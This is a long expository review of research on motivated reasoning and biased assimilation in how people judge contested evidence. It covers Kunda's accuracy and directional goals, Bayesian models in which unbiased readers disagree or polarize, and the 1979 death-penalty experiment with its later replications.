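# Motivated Reasoning and Biased Assimilation in Judging Contested Claims

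## What motivated reasoning is

In motivated reasoning, a wish to reach a particular conclusion, and not only a wish to be accurate, shapes how a person handles evidence. Social and political psychologists have done most of the research, on subjects including gun control, climate change and coffee. The observation goes back at least to 1620, when Francis Bacon complained that the human understanding, once it has settled on a view, draws everything else in to support it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, opens with this passage.

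Two students, one who supports the death penalty and one who opposes it, might read the same two summaries of research on whether it deters murder. The first summary compares neighbouring states with and without capital punishment and concludes that it deters murder. The second compares murder rates before and after a change in the law and concludes that it does not. The supporter finds the first study careful and complains that the second covers too few states and ignores whatever else was changing. The opponent admires the second study and makes much the same complaints about the first. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports this pattern among 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of them on each side. Both students in the example think they are talking about research methods, and in a sense they are. It is harder than it seems to establish whether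 what they want to be true influenced their verdicts.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

In the 1970s, critics challenged the idea that wishes affect reasoning. They pointed out that a self-serving conclusion may simply be the one that a person's prior beliefs make most plausible. A prior belief is how probable someone thinks a claim is before seeing the new evidence. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) replied by asking what mental steps would let a wish affect a conclusion. Her answer starts by distinguishing accuracy goals from directional goals, as most later research has done. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer.

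Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving participants more reason to avoid mistakes without making any answer more attractive. For example, they tell participants that they will have to justify their judgements to others. Participants who expect this rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, the instruction reduced bias only if participants received it before they saw the information, which suggests that they took in the information more carefully and did not just hedge their answers afterwards.

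Wanting to be accurate does not always correct bias, however. Kunda describes a follow-up to the death-penalty study in which participants still gave lopsided ratings after being told to be objective and unbiased. The ratings evened out when participants asked themselves how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Her explanation is that wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better way of reasoning available and recognise it as better.

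On her account, a directional goal works largely through memory. Someone who wants to believe a conclusion searches memory for beliefs and rules that could support it, and may combine them into new supporting beliefs. The search retrieves only part of what the person knows, and the person does not notice that they would have retrieved a different part if they had wanted a different conclusion.

People cannot believe whatever they like. They draw the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would persuade what Kunda calls a "dispassionate observer". In an experiment she ran with William Klein, participants saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history trivia questions and were randomly assigned to expect him as their partner or their opponent in a coming game. Those who expected an opponent rated his knowledge of history lower. They also thought that luck played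 a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it, both of which would make a perfect score less impressive. Yet even they judged him better than average. In another experiment, men who expected to date a woman did not rate her as more likable than did men who expected only a brief meeting, although expecting a date had raised liking in earlier research. The men knew little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colours, and Kunda thinks this gave them too little information to justify a higher rating.

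The two students can easily find flaws to cite, because almost any study of murder rates covers few states or leaves out some variable. Kunda notes that in the original experiment, a study's result alone swayed both supporters and opponents before they received a list of criticisms. She concludes that people will refute unwelcome evidence if they can, and believe it if they cannot.

Hutmacher and colleagues think a person can hold both goals at once, caring a great deal about being right while still hoping for a certain answer. They follow the common practice of reserving the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the directional goal dominates. Kunda suspected that having both goals might even increase bias, since a person who works harder also finds better justifications for the answer they want, but in 1990 she knew of no serious attempt to test this.

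### The main biases

Researchers use several terms for what the two students do or might do, and they do not always distinguish the terms. Below, evidence is congenial if it agrees with a person's existing beliefs or their group's views, and uncongenial if it goes against them.

Biased assimilation means rating congenial evidence as stronger than uncongenial evidence of equal quality. This is what the two students plainly do.

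Disconfirmation bias means putting more effort into finding fault with arguments that contradict one's beliefs than with arguments that support them. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) proposes that reading an argument automatically brings the reader's prior beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for material that would undermine it, and whatever the search brings up counts against the argument. Because searching takes time, the model predicts that people will read conflicting arguments more slowly and raise more objections to them. Both predictions held in the paper's experiments.

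The students could show biased assimilation without this extra effort. If each has mostly stored arguments for their own side, whatever comes to mind will favour that side, and their ratings will diverge even if both spend the same two minutes on each summary. Edwards and Smith treat this as a rival explanation of the death-penalty result. A student could also make the extra effort without showing biased assimilation. The supporter might spend an hour looking for flaws in the uncongenial study, find none worth mentioning, and rate it as highly as the other.

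Attitude polarization means that opposed groups move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Biased assimilation does not necessarily lead to it, because a person can rate an uncongenial study harshly and still learn something from it. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the death-penalty experiment with online participants in 2014 and found the same bias in how people rated the studies. But when they randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that polarization is also consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and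 became moderate. Only the first group polarized in the strict sense, and such people were uncommon.

Unlike these, identity-protective cognition names a motive as well as a pattern. It means handling evidence in ways that protect the beliefs that mark a person as a member of their group. The term is closely associated with Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School. In *Key Insight*, an excerpt from a 2011 law review article, he illustrates it with an experiment from the 1950s. Students from two colleges watched a film of a football match between their teams, and the best predictor of whether they agreed with a disputed refereeing decision was which team it favoured. Kahan argues that people depend on families, churches and parties for material and emotional support, so agreeing with a claim that embarrasses the group can put that support at risk. Being right often brings the individual little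 benefit in return. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change, for example, has no noticeable effect on the climate. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) concludes from this that identity-protective reasoning can be perfectly rational for the individual.

A student whose friends and relatives all favour the death penalty may therefore have a reason unrelated to murder rates to resist the second summary. But a student who reached the same opinion alone and never told anyone could give the same ratings. People can also protect an identity without rating any evidence, by avoiding uncongenial sources, trusting members of their own group more than outsiders, or, like the football spectators, seeing a different foul.

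### Confirmation bias and lack of knowledge

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits a belief or hypothesis, and it needs no wish. In one experiment that Kunda describes, participants read a long account of a person's behaviour. Some days later they had to judge whether this person suited a particular job. When the job called for an extravert, participants recalled more extraverted behaviour and found the person suitable; when it called for an introvert, other participants did the corresponding thing. None of them had any evident stake in the answer. The question sent them looking for examples that fitted it. (Some authors use the term more narrowly. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, reserve it for seeking out congenial sources when one is free to choose.)

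Kunda concedes that the two phenomena may work through mostly the same processes. A wish may only determine which question people ask themselves ("Is my date nice?"), which they then answer through ordinary hypothesis testing. Kahan distinguishes the two more sharply. In confirmation bias, the prior belief determines how much weight a person gives new evidence. In politically motivated reasoning, a wish to stay in line with the group produces both the prior belief and the weighting, so they are correlated but neither causes the other. Researchers could test this distinction with people who doubt climate change because they associate it with restrictions on free markets. They could give these people information that changes that association but not their belief about the climate. These people should then treat new evidence differently if group loyalty matters, and as before if only the prior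 belief does.

Most studies have not separated the effects of prior beliefs from those of wishes. Supporters of the death penalty both believe that it deters and would like it to, and Kunda grants that the students in the 1979 experiment may have marked down the uncongenial study only because its result seemed implausible to them. Hutmacher and colleagues call this a problem of observational equivalence, meaning that both explanations predict the same data. The trivia game avoids the problem because chance decided whether the man was a partner or an opponent, so prior beliefs about him could not have differed systematically between the groups. The game is good evidence that a wish can bias a judgement, but not that one did so in the death-penalty study. For political topics, Hutmacher and colleagues point to a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked participants separately whether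 they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. Some participants judged the methods of an invented study without seeing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias, though people may have come to believe in the policy because they liked it.

Another explanation is simple lack of knowledge. In a working paper, Kahan and his co-authors use the name "Science Comprehension Thesis" for the idea that the public disagrees about risks because it lacks the knowledge and reasoning ability to follow the science. Mistakes that come from ignorance alone should affect congenial and uncongenial claims alike, and education should reduce them. But someone who has heard only one side's arguments will make one-sided mistakes even without wanting either side to be right. Edwards and Smith guarded against this by choosing issues on which supporters and opponents reported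 about the same amount of knowledge, and they still found the bias.

### Lay people and opposed experts

Motivated reasoning matters most where people cannot check the evidence themselves. Few voters can re-analyse murder rates and few patients can repeat a clinical trial, so they have to decide whom to believe. Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, cite survey results that cast doubt on whether expert opinion can serve as neutral ground. In the survey, 78% of Americans on the political left said that most scientists agree global temperatures are rising, against 19% on the right. When asked whether most scientists agree that nuclear waste can be buried safely, 37% of the right said yes, against 20% of the left, which put the right closer to the reports of the US National Academy of Sciences.

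A survey cannot show whether people distorted the facts or had just read different news, but experiments come closer. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a survey experiment in *Political Psychology*, confirmed that American adults judge expert knowledge, and the experts who promote it, by how well they fit the adults' own policy views, especially when those views carry strong moral conviction. If people choose between experts this way, they may reject the expert with the better evidence in favor of the one whose conclusion they prefer. The same worry applies to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge picks one.

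### Three kinds of measurement

Studies of motivated reasoning mostly measure one of three things. In some, participants rate evidence by judging how convincing a study is, how well it was conducted, and how trustworthy its source is. Others measure how participants' beliefs change. A third group measures how accurately participants answer questions, which requires the researchers to know the correct answers.

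These measures can give different results for the same person. Suppose the supporter begins by thinking it 80% likely that the death penalty deters murder, reads the study that challenges her view, calls it poor work, and afterwards says 70%. Her rating of the study looks biased, but her belief has moved toward the evidence. Her accuracy can't be judged without knowing whether the death penalty actually deters murder.

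Two ways of measuring the same thing can also give conflicting results. Lord and colleagues asked students to report how far their views had shifted, and their answers indicated that the two sides had polarized. Later researchers asked people for their views before and after seeing the evidence and calculated the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change this way has found polarization.

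Accuracy can miss bias altogether, even though it seems the safest of the three. Carter and McKenna imagine a student, Tim, who accepts whatever the people around him approve of. He grows up in a household that respects climate science, so he believes, correctly, that human activity is warming the planet. His double, raised in a household that scorns climate science, believes the opposite for the same kind of reason. Tim would pass a test of factual knowledge about the climate, and his double would fail it.

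## Theory: how unbiased people can disagree about the same evidence

To show that a wish has distorted someone's view of the evidence, researchers need a standard for how that person would have judged it without the wish. Most use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. However, two people who follow the rule perfectly can rate the same studies in opposite ways, and in some circumstances their beliefs can move further apart after they read them.

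### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to follow with odds in place of probabilities. A probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1, and a probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 1 to 4. When someone learns of new evidence about a claim,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose a study finds fewer murders in states with the death penalty, and this finding is three times as likely if the penalty deters murder as if it does not. The ratio is then 3, and a reader should triple their odds that the penalty deters murder. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

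Two people who accept the same likelihood ratio must move in the same direction, whatever they believed before. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call this parallel updating. People who update this way can still take a long time to agree. If one person's odds are 4 to 1 and another's are 1 to 4, the first person's odds are 16 times as high, and they are still 16 times as high after new evidence triples both. Continued disagreement after seeing the same evidence is therefore not a sign of bias.

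### A source that may be unreliable

Readers seldom know a study's likelihood ratio. They have to estimate it from how much they trust whoever reports it, so readers who differ in that trust rate the same study differently.

Two hypothetical readers, Ruth and Carl, disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder. Ruth thinks it 80% likely that it does, and Carl thinks it 20% likely. Both think that any given source is reliable with probability 0.6. A reliable source reports the truth 90% of the time. An unreliable one does so half the time, which makes its reports uninformative. If the death penalty deters murder, the probability that a source says so is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If it does not, the probability that a source says it does is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. The likelihood ratio of a report in favour of deterrence is therefore 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.85. After one such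 report, Ruth's probability that the death penalty deters murder rises from 0.8 to about 0.92, and Carl's rises from 0.2 to about 0.42.

A second source, which both readers initially trusted as much as the first, then reports that the death penalty does not deter. Its ratio is 0.26 / 0.74, which exactly cancels the earlier one, so both readers return to their original beliefs about deterrence. They have still learned something about the sources, because one of the two must be wrong. If the death penalty deters, the favourable source is reliable with probability 0.54 / 0.74, or 0.73, and the unfavourable one with probability 0.06 / 0.26, or 0.23. If it does not deter, the two probabilities are swapped. Ruth does not know whether it deters, so she weights the two cases by her own belief. Her probability that the favourable source is reliable is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.23, or about 0.63.

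| | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in deterrence at the start | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After one report in favour | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| After one report on each side | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Final trust in the favourable source | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Final trust in the unfavourable source | 0.33 | 0.63 |

These ratings are lopsided in the same way as those in the original death-penalty study, even though neither reader wants either conclusion to be true and their beliefs have not polarized. Most of the imbalance comes from lost trust in the source that disagrees with the reader. Ruth's trust in the source that agrees with her has barely risen from 0.60, while her trust in the other has nearly halved, which an observer could easily mistake for disconfirmation bias. Carl had already lowered his trust in the favourable source from 0.60 to 0.44 after seeing only its report, even as he moved toward its conclusion.

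The difference in trust also carries over to other subjects. If the favourable source next reports on an unrelated question, its report will have a likelihood ratio of about 3.0 for Ruth and 1.7 for Carl, so they will weigh the same evidence differently even if they have never disagreed about that question.

### Models that include a motive

Kahan, in *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* (PMRP), starts from the same rule, but in his model people's political identity determines the likelihood ratio, rather than the quality of the evidence. The ratio is high for evidence that supports their group's position and low for evidence that undermines it. Suppose Ruth and Carl each accept the ratio of 2.85 for the report that suits their group and treat the other as worthless, with a ratio of 1. After the same two reports, Ruth puts the probability at 0.92 and Carl puts it at 0.08.

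People with this kind of bias can still update in the same direction as everyone else. If Carl shrinks the likelihood ratio of an uncongenial report from 2.85 to 1.5, he still moves toward its conclusion, from a probability of 0.20 to 0.27. Parallel updating therefore does not refute Kahan's model, but it limits how strong the bias can be.

Confirmation bias requires an existing opinion, but the influence of identity should not. Democrats and Republicans who have no opinion on a new issue would be expected to weigh the evidence differently as soon as they can tell which conclusion each side favors.

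Kahan also uses the model to reject several common ways of testing for bias. People who keep their opinion after reading a contrary study may have given it full weight but started from a strong prior. People who have heard an argument many times may properly give it a likelihood ratio of 1, because they have already taken it into account. And if an experimenter shows liberals one contrary study and conservatives a different one, the two studies may not be equally strong. Kahan prefers to change the political meaning of a single piece of evidence and test whether people give it a different weight, although critics reply that changing the political meaning also changes which prior beliefs are relevant.

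Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, model voters who judge an incumbent politician partly by what they would like to believe. They separate two effects of this wish, divergence (voters with different preferences hold different beliefs) and desensitization (beliefs respond less to the incumbent's performance). Suppose one voter puts the probability that the incumbent is competent at 0.8 after a good term and 0.6 after a bad one, while another puts it at 0.5 and 0.3. Their beliefs diverge, but both respond to performance. If both voters instead put it at 0.55 after a good term and 0.50 after a bad one, they would agree but barely respond to performance. In the model, desensitization generally does more than divergence to help bad politicians escape accountability, although the partisan gap gets most of the attention. The paper also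 shows that its motivated voters correspond to fully Bayesian voters with different preferences or information, so voting records alone would not reveal which kind of voter a country has.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that desires affect belief at a later stage. In his model, people first work out the probabilities correctly and unconsciously, then choose what to believe by the expected value of believing it, much as Pascal recommended belief in God as a good bet. In his example, a person gives climate change a probability of 0.2. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not, so the expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person consciously believes in climate change, with a confidence equal to the difference, 1.6. Unlike Kahan's partisans, this person has weighed the evidence fairly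 and then chosen a belief that goes against the result. Rigoli offers the model to clarify the concept and does not try to show that people reason this way. The model would be hard to test without a separate measure of the values, because suitable values can produce almost any belief.

### When unbiased people move apart

Ruth and Carl returned to their starting points, but in some experiments opponents have ended up further apart than before. Many authors have regarded this as plainly irrational. Jern and colleagues show that whether it is irrational depends on how the evidence is connected to the claim.

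Their simplest illustration is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has white and Bob thinks Jones does, so Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player and Bob concludes that Jones is. They agree about chess and about the position on the board, but because they differ on who has white, the likelihood ratio for Smith being the stronger player is above 1 for Alice and below 1 for Bob.

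In general, two people who agree on how the claim, the evidence and other factors are related can move in opposite directions only if one of those other factors also affects the evidence and they hold different beliefs about it. When there is only one report, it is not enough for one person to trust the source less than the other does. A report from a worthless source has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves belief in the claim unchanged, so a person would have to think the source systematically wrong before its report could push them the other way.

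Jern and colleagues apply this to the death-penalty study by adding expert opinion. Suppose that when most experts are right about deterrence, 90% of studies reach the correct conclusion, and that when most experts are wrong, their bias makes a study equally likely to come out either way. Ruth and Carl, who still put the probability of deterrence at 0.8 and 0.2, each think it 80% likely that most experts disagree with them. They then read one study on each side. The probability of this split is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong, so it suggests that the experts are wrong. Ruth thinks the experts probably reject deterrence, so her belief in it rises to 0.88. Carl thinks they probably accept it, so his belief falls to 0.12.

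The result depends heavily on the assumption that each side expects the experts to be against it. If Ruth and Carl each thought it 80% likely that the experts were on their own side, the same two studies would bring their beliefs closer together, to 0.69 and 0.31. In the survey that Carter and McKenna cite, people were more inclined to think that scientists agreed with their own side, so this model is doubtful as an account of real readers. Jern and colleagues also offer a model without experts, in which the deterrent effect can have four strengths from very weak to very strong. One study reports a very weak effect and the other a very strong one. Ruth finds a very weak effect implausible and treats that study as noise, so her belief that the penalty deters rises to about 0.85. Jern and colleagues claim only that the original data cannot rule out such explanations. To check that their examples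 were not freak cases, they drew the probabilities in their models at random, and between about 5% and 12% of the draws produced divergence. Rational polarization is therefore possible without special tuning, but it is far from the usual outcome.

In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) make the stronger claim that the polarization found in some experiments is often what one should expect from unbiased people. They also want a theory that explains why other experiments find no polarization.

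In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025) tested whether people diverge when Bayes' rule says they should. They repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues, this time with 314 American adults. Participants had to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, which were divided equally into two types. Different groups saw different figures for how common each disease was. They then learned the results of two tests, each correct 70% of the time, that pointed to diseases of opposite types. In the condition designed to polarize, one result named a disease that the participant had reason to think common, and the other named one they had reason to think rare. A perfect reasoner who began with a probability of 0.65 for one type should have risen to 0.83, and one who began at 0.35 should have fallen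 to 0.17.

About 45% of participants became more certain in this condition, compared with about 31% in a control condition. But average certainty was almost the same as in the control condition, so people polarized less than the rule requires. In the best-fitting model, people keep only two possibilities in mind at a time. In a further experiment with 1,206 adults, half were told that one answer would raise their taxes by 5%. This had no significant effect on how they updated their beliefs, and models that included a motive fitted worse than the one that did not. But a hypothetical tax is a weak substitute for lifelong party loyalty, and the paper reports preliminary signs that personal relevance affected what people believed before they saw any test results.

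Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that all of these models miss the fact that people can sometimes predict how their own opinions will shift. When he left for a liberal university and a friend took a job in a rural town, both could have predicted which way their opinions on guns would drift. Standard Bayesians cannot expect such a drift in their own opinions, because their present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might come to hold, weighted by how likely each is. Ruth, at 0.8, expects a favourable first report with probability 0.644, which would take her to 0.919, and an unfavourable one with probability 0.356, which would take her down to 0.584. The weighted average is 0.8. Alice and Bob obey the same constraint, so they cannot predict that they will diverge, though a bystander who knows what is on the board can.

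Dorst's solution relies on ambiguous evidence, which leaves people unsure how they ought to respond. In his example, someone sees a few letters with gaps between them and has to say whether any word fits. If they find a word, they can be certain, but if they find nothing, they may have missed one, so Dorst thinks they should stay near 50%. Each search can only help their accuracy, yet over many such puzzles their average confidence will predictably rise. He believes that arguments work similarly. People find it easier to recognise flaws in arguments against their view than in arguments for it, so honest scrutiny can steadily make them more confident in that view.

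Dorst's argument depends largely on whether it is reasonable to stay near 50% after a failed search. People who knew that they find a word half the time when there is one should drop to one third after failing, and the drift would then disappear. The argument requires that people cannot know their own abilities this well, which seems plausible for political argument but less so for word puzzles.

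### Druckman and McGrath's argument

If unbiased people can produce lopsided ratings and even polarization, these findings may say little about motives. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, develop this thought into a general objection. It has five premises:

1. To demonstrate directional reasoning, a researcher must show that people have a directional goal and that the goal shapes how they handle information.
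2. Bayes' rule combines a prior belief with new evidence, but it leaves open how credible a person should find the evidence.
3. People who want only to be accurate can therefore differ in whom they trust.
4. People tend to trust sources that share their beliefs, so differences in trust follow the same lines as differences in belief.
5. Most studies record which sources people choose, how they react to a message, or how their beliefs change, and do not observe the goal.

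They conclude that most of the findings on climate change fit both accounts. People who are sure of global warming later choose less conservative media, but they may do so because they consider those media more accurate. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus moved Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans but not knowledgeable Republicans. The last group may have been defending a belief, or they may have had little trust in climate scientists. Even a backlash, in which people move away from a message, can occur without bias. In another experiment, three of eight messages in favour of climate policy lowered Republican support. A listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposite interests can sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker recommends.

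Druckman and McGrath say there is little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is common or rare. They say the question matters for anyone who wants to change minds, because someone with a directional goal needs a different goal, while someone who distrusts scientists needs evidence from a person they trust.

Druckman and McGrath's definition of accuracy, however, requires someone who wants to be accurate to evaluate evidence independently of the belief in question, though general trust in scientists may play a part. Ruth and Carl's final ratings fail this requirement, and Druckman and McGrath would list such a pattern among the directional mechanisms, even though neither reader has a directional goal. One could apply the requirement only to the weight the readers gave each report when they updated, which was the same for both. Lopsided ratings would then be even weaker evidence of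 a motive than Druckman and McGrath suggest.

They do cite one study that varied the goal itself, using a 2007 American energy law. Participants normally supported the law if they heard that their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. When the experimenters told them they would have to justify their positions, the endorsements no longer affected those positions. Differences in trust alone would not obviously predict this. But people who use a survey to show support for their party may answer more carefully when they expect questions, without changing what they believe.

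### Trusting a source because it agrees

Critics can challenge the premise about trust. Distrusting scientists because they keep reaching unwelcome conclusions looks more like a symptom of motivated reasoning than an alternative explanation for the disagreement.

Kahan grants that weighing evidence by its fit with one's prior is consistent with Bayes' rule, which only multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, however that ratio was chosen. But he argues that a person who wants accurate beliefs should choose the likelihood ratio using standards that do not depend on the prior. No evidence can change the person's mind if the prior alone determines the weight, but if it determines only part of the weight, the person will still get closer to the truth, though more slowly.

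This goes too far as a general rule. Williams (2023) points out in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* that scientists should be more sceptical of a study that contradicts a well-established result, and Koehler, who studied how scientists judge research, gave formal arguments for this. But people must not count their own opinion twice. Ruth was entitled to conclude that the favourable source is probably the better one. If she then used this new trust to weigh the same two reports again, she would give them ratios of about 3.0 and 0.58, and her belief would rise from 0.80 to 0.88, while Carl's would fall to 0.12. In the model with biased experts, the two readers reached the same figures, to two decimal places, without making any mistake, so nobody could tell from the beliefs alone which case had occurred.

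Wanting something to be true can also directly affect what people trust. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little 2019) models people who want to think well of a politician and therefore also change their beliefs about the newspapers that report on him. Little, Mack and Pepinsky (2026) extend this kind of reasoning to political parties in a model of repeated elections. A party that wants to believe voters share its views can explain a defeat by deciding that the election was unfair, and over many elections the parties disagree more and more about fairness. An outsider who measured only the parties' trust in the electoral system would find that each party's reaction to the next result followed sensibly from that trust.

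The psychologist Keith Stanovich similarly replies that the prior beliefs people bring to an experiment may themselves come from motivated reasoning. Williams thinks this may be true but that the experiments cannot show it, because they provide no evidence of where those beliefs came from. He disagrees that the debate has reached a dead end, since scientists also choose between theories by how simple they are and how much they explain. He proposes that partisans are motivated to advocate for their side, like unpaid press secretaries. That motive would explain why they sometimes embrace beliefs that distress them, which is hard to understand if they believe whatever comforts them.

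A better experiment can also remove the ambiguity. Had Ruth started at exactly 0.5, a single report in either direction would have left her trust in the source at 0.6. Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses this fact. Participants answered a factual question with a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below the guess, from a source that was either always right or always wrong. Given their own beliefs, either source was equally likely to send either message, so an unbiased person would learn nothing about which source sent it. Participants still put too much trust in messages that favoured their political party. Prior beliefs about the answer cannot explain this if the guesses were honest, so the result is some of the best evidence that wishes affect trust.

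Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, asks at what point in reasoning a wish affects belief. Participants saw a ball drawn from one of two urns and judged which urn it came from. The ball could have come from either of two carts, and the same colour could point to different urns depending on the cart. In some rounds participants earned more if the computer had picked a particular urn, so they had a reason to hope for it. Over 60% of participants weighed both possible carts, as Bayes' rule requires, and the hope raised their belief in the urn that paid more by only 0.5 percentage points. About 17% picked whichever cart best fitted the ball and reasoned as if it were certainly the right one, and their belief in the urn that paid more rose by 8.4 points. In Qiao's theory, a small bias can switch such people from one explanation to another and so change their beliefs a lot. Someone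 who decides outright that one source is honest and the other is not, instead of settling on 0.63 and 0.33 as Ruth does, may be open to the same effect, though people have much less to protect when judging coloured balls than when judging politics.

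## Experiments that give opponents the same mixed evidence

A direct way to look for bias is to give people on opposite sides of a question the same evidence, some of it favouring each side, and record how they judge it. Lord and colleagues did this with evidence on the death penalty. They concluded that people rate evidence by whether it supports their existing views, and that mixed evidence therefore drives opponents further apart. Later experiments have repeatedly reproduced the lopsided ratings, but the claim that opponents move apart has held up much less well, because of how the original experiment measured change and because it had no comparison group.

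### The 1979 experiment

The researchers asked 151 Stanford undergraduates whether they favoured capital punishment, whether they believed it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported their views. They picked the 48 participants from those with strong and consistent answers. They invented both studies. For some students the comparison of neighbouring states found deterrence, and for others the before-and-after comparison did, so students could not have preferred the study that agreed with them just because it always used the better method.

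Students received each study in stages. They first read a card that gave only the result, and marked on scales from −8 to 8 how far it had changed their view of capital punishment and their belief in deterrence. They then read how the study worked, what critics had said and how the authors had replied. In one version, the authors had picked ten pairs of neighbouring states and found more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of them. Critics objected that a different ten pairs might have shown the opposite, and the authors replied with a new set, in which seven of the ten pairs showed the same result. Every reader therefore had both an objection to the study and a defence of it to draw on. Students rated how well the authors had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in a short essay, and marked again how far their views had changed. They then repeated these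 steps with the other study.

In *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) report repeating the procedure in 2014 with 118 online participants and only small updates to the wording, such as the dates. The table shows the average answers from both years.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | 4.0 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
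| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| How convincing: study that found deterrence | 1.4 | 4.0 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study that found none | −1.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported shift on capital punishment, both studies | +1.5 | +2.6 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| Reported shift on deterrence, both studies | +1.4 | +2.8 | −1.8 | −3.5 |

The 2014 participants gave higher ratings throughout, but the gaps between their ratings of the two studies differed from those in 1979 by only about half a point on average. The 1979 opponents gave even the study that supported their view −0.3 for quality, and preferred it only because they thought the other one was worse.

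The experiment became famous for the results in the bottom two rows. After reading the same material, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed.

The students' earlier answers fit this explanation less well. When they had seen only the result cards, both sides reported shifting their beliefs in the direction of each result. A finding of deterrence raised supporters' belief in deterrence by 1.9 points and opponents' by 0.7, while the contrary finding lowered it by 0.9 and 1.6. Supporters reported that a study finding no deterrence had strengthened their belief in deterrence, by 0.7 points, only after they had read the details, criticisms and replies. Kunda drew on this pattern when she argued that people accept unwelcome evidence they cannot refute, but the 2014 replication gives that argument weaker support. After seeing only the result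 card that contradicted their view, supporters in the replication reported a fall of 0.3 points and opponents a rise of 0.2. In groups of 50 and 68 people, changes that small are hard to distinguish from no change.

### Reported change and measured change

The students in the 1979 study reported only how much their opinions had changed, so they had to recall their earlier opinion and compare it with their current one. A student who has just written an essay on the flaws of a study that contradicts her view may instead report her opinion of that study.

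Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, tested in four studies whether mixed evidence polarizes attitudes. On capital punishment, participants reported that their views had polarized, especially if those views were extreme, but measurements before and after showed no polarization. On affirmative action, participants rated essays in a biased way but did not report polarization. The researchers also expected participants who said their views had hardened to write especially strong essays, but those participants did not.

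The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* lists four other replications, published between 1985 and 2012, including one by Munro and Ditto (1997) on scientific information about stereotypes. None of their findings on measured change contradict those of Miller and colleagues.

Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured both actual and self-reported belief change in the same people. He asked 662 students whether violent video games increase aggression, on a scale from −5 (strongly decrease) to 5 (strongly increase). They then read summaries of two invented studies, one that found an effect and one that did not. The 397 believers rated the quality of the study that found an effect at 4.7 out of 7 and the other at 3.2. The 265 sceptics rated them at 3.4 and 4.2. When asked whether their belief had changed, believers said they were slightly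 more convinced that games increase aggression (+0.12), and sceptics said they were slightly less convinced (−0.20). But when they answered the original question again, the believers' average had fallen from 2.42 to 2.02 and the sceptics' had risen from −0.97 to −0.65. The gap between the groups had shrunk from about 3.4 points to 2.7, although the changes they reported would have widened it.

Participants' ratings of the studies weakly predicted how far they said their views had moved (r = 0.19), but did not significantly predict how far their views had actually moved.

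The two groups may have moved closer even if the summaries had no effect, because Greitemeyer sorted people by their first answer, which is partly chance. Some people were counted as believers because they happened to answer higher than usual, and on average they will answer lower the next time, whatever they read in between. Likewise, some sceptics happened to answer lower than usual and will on average answer higher. Measuring views before and after removes the problem with self-reports, but it cannot separate the effect of the evidence from changes that would have happened anyway.

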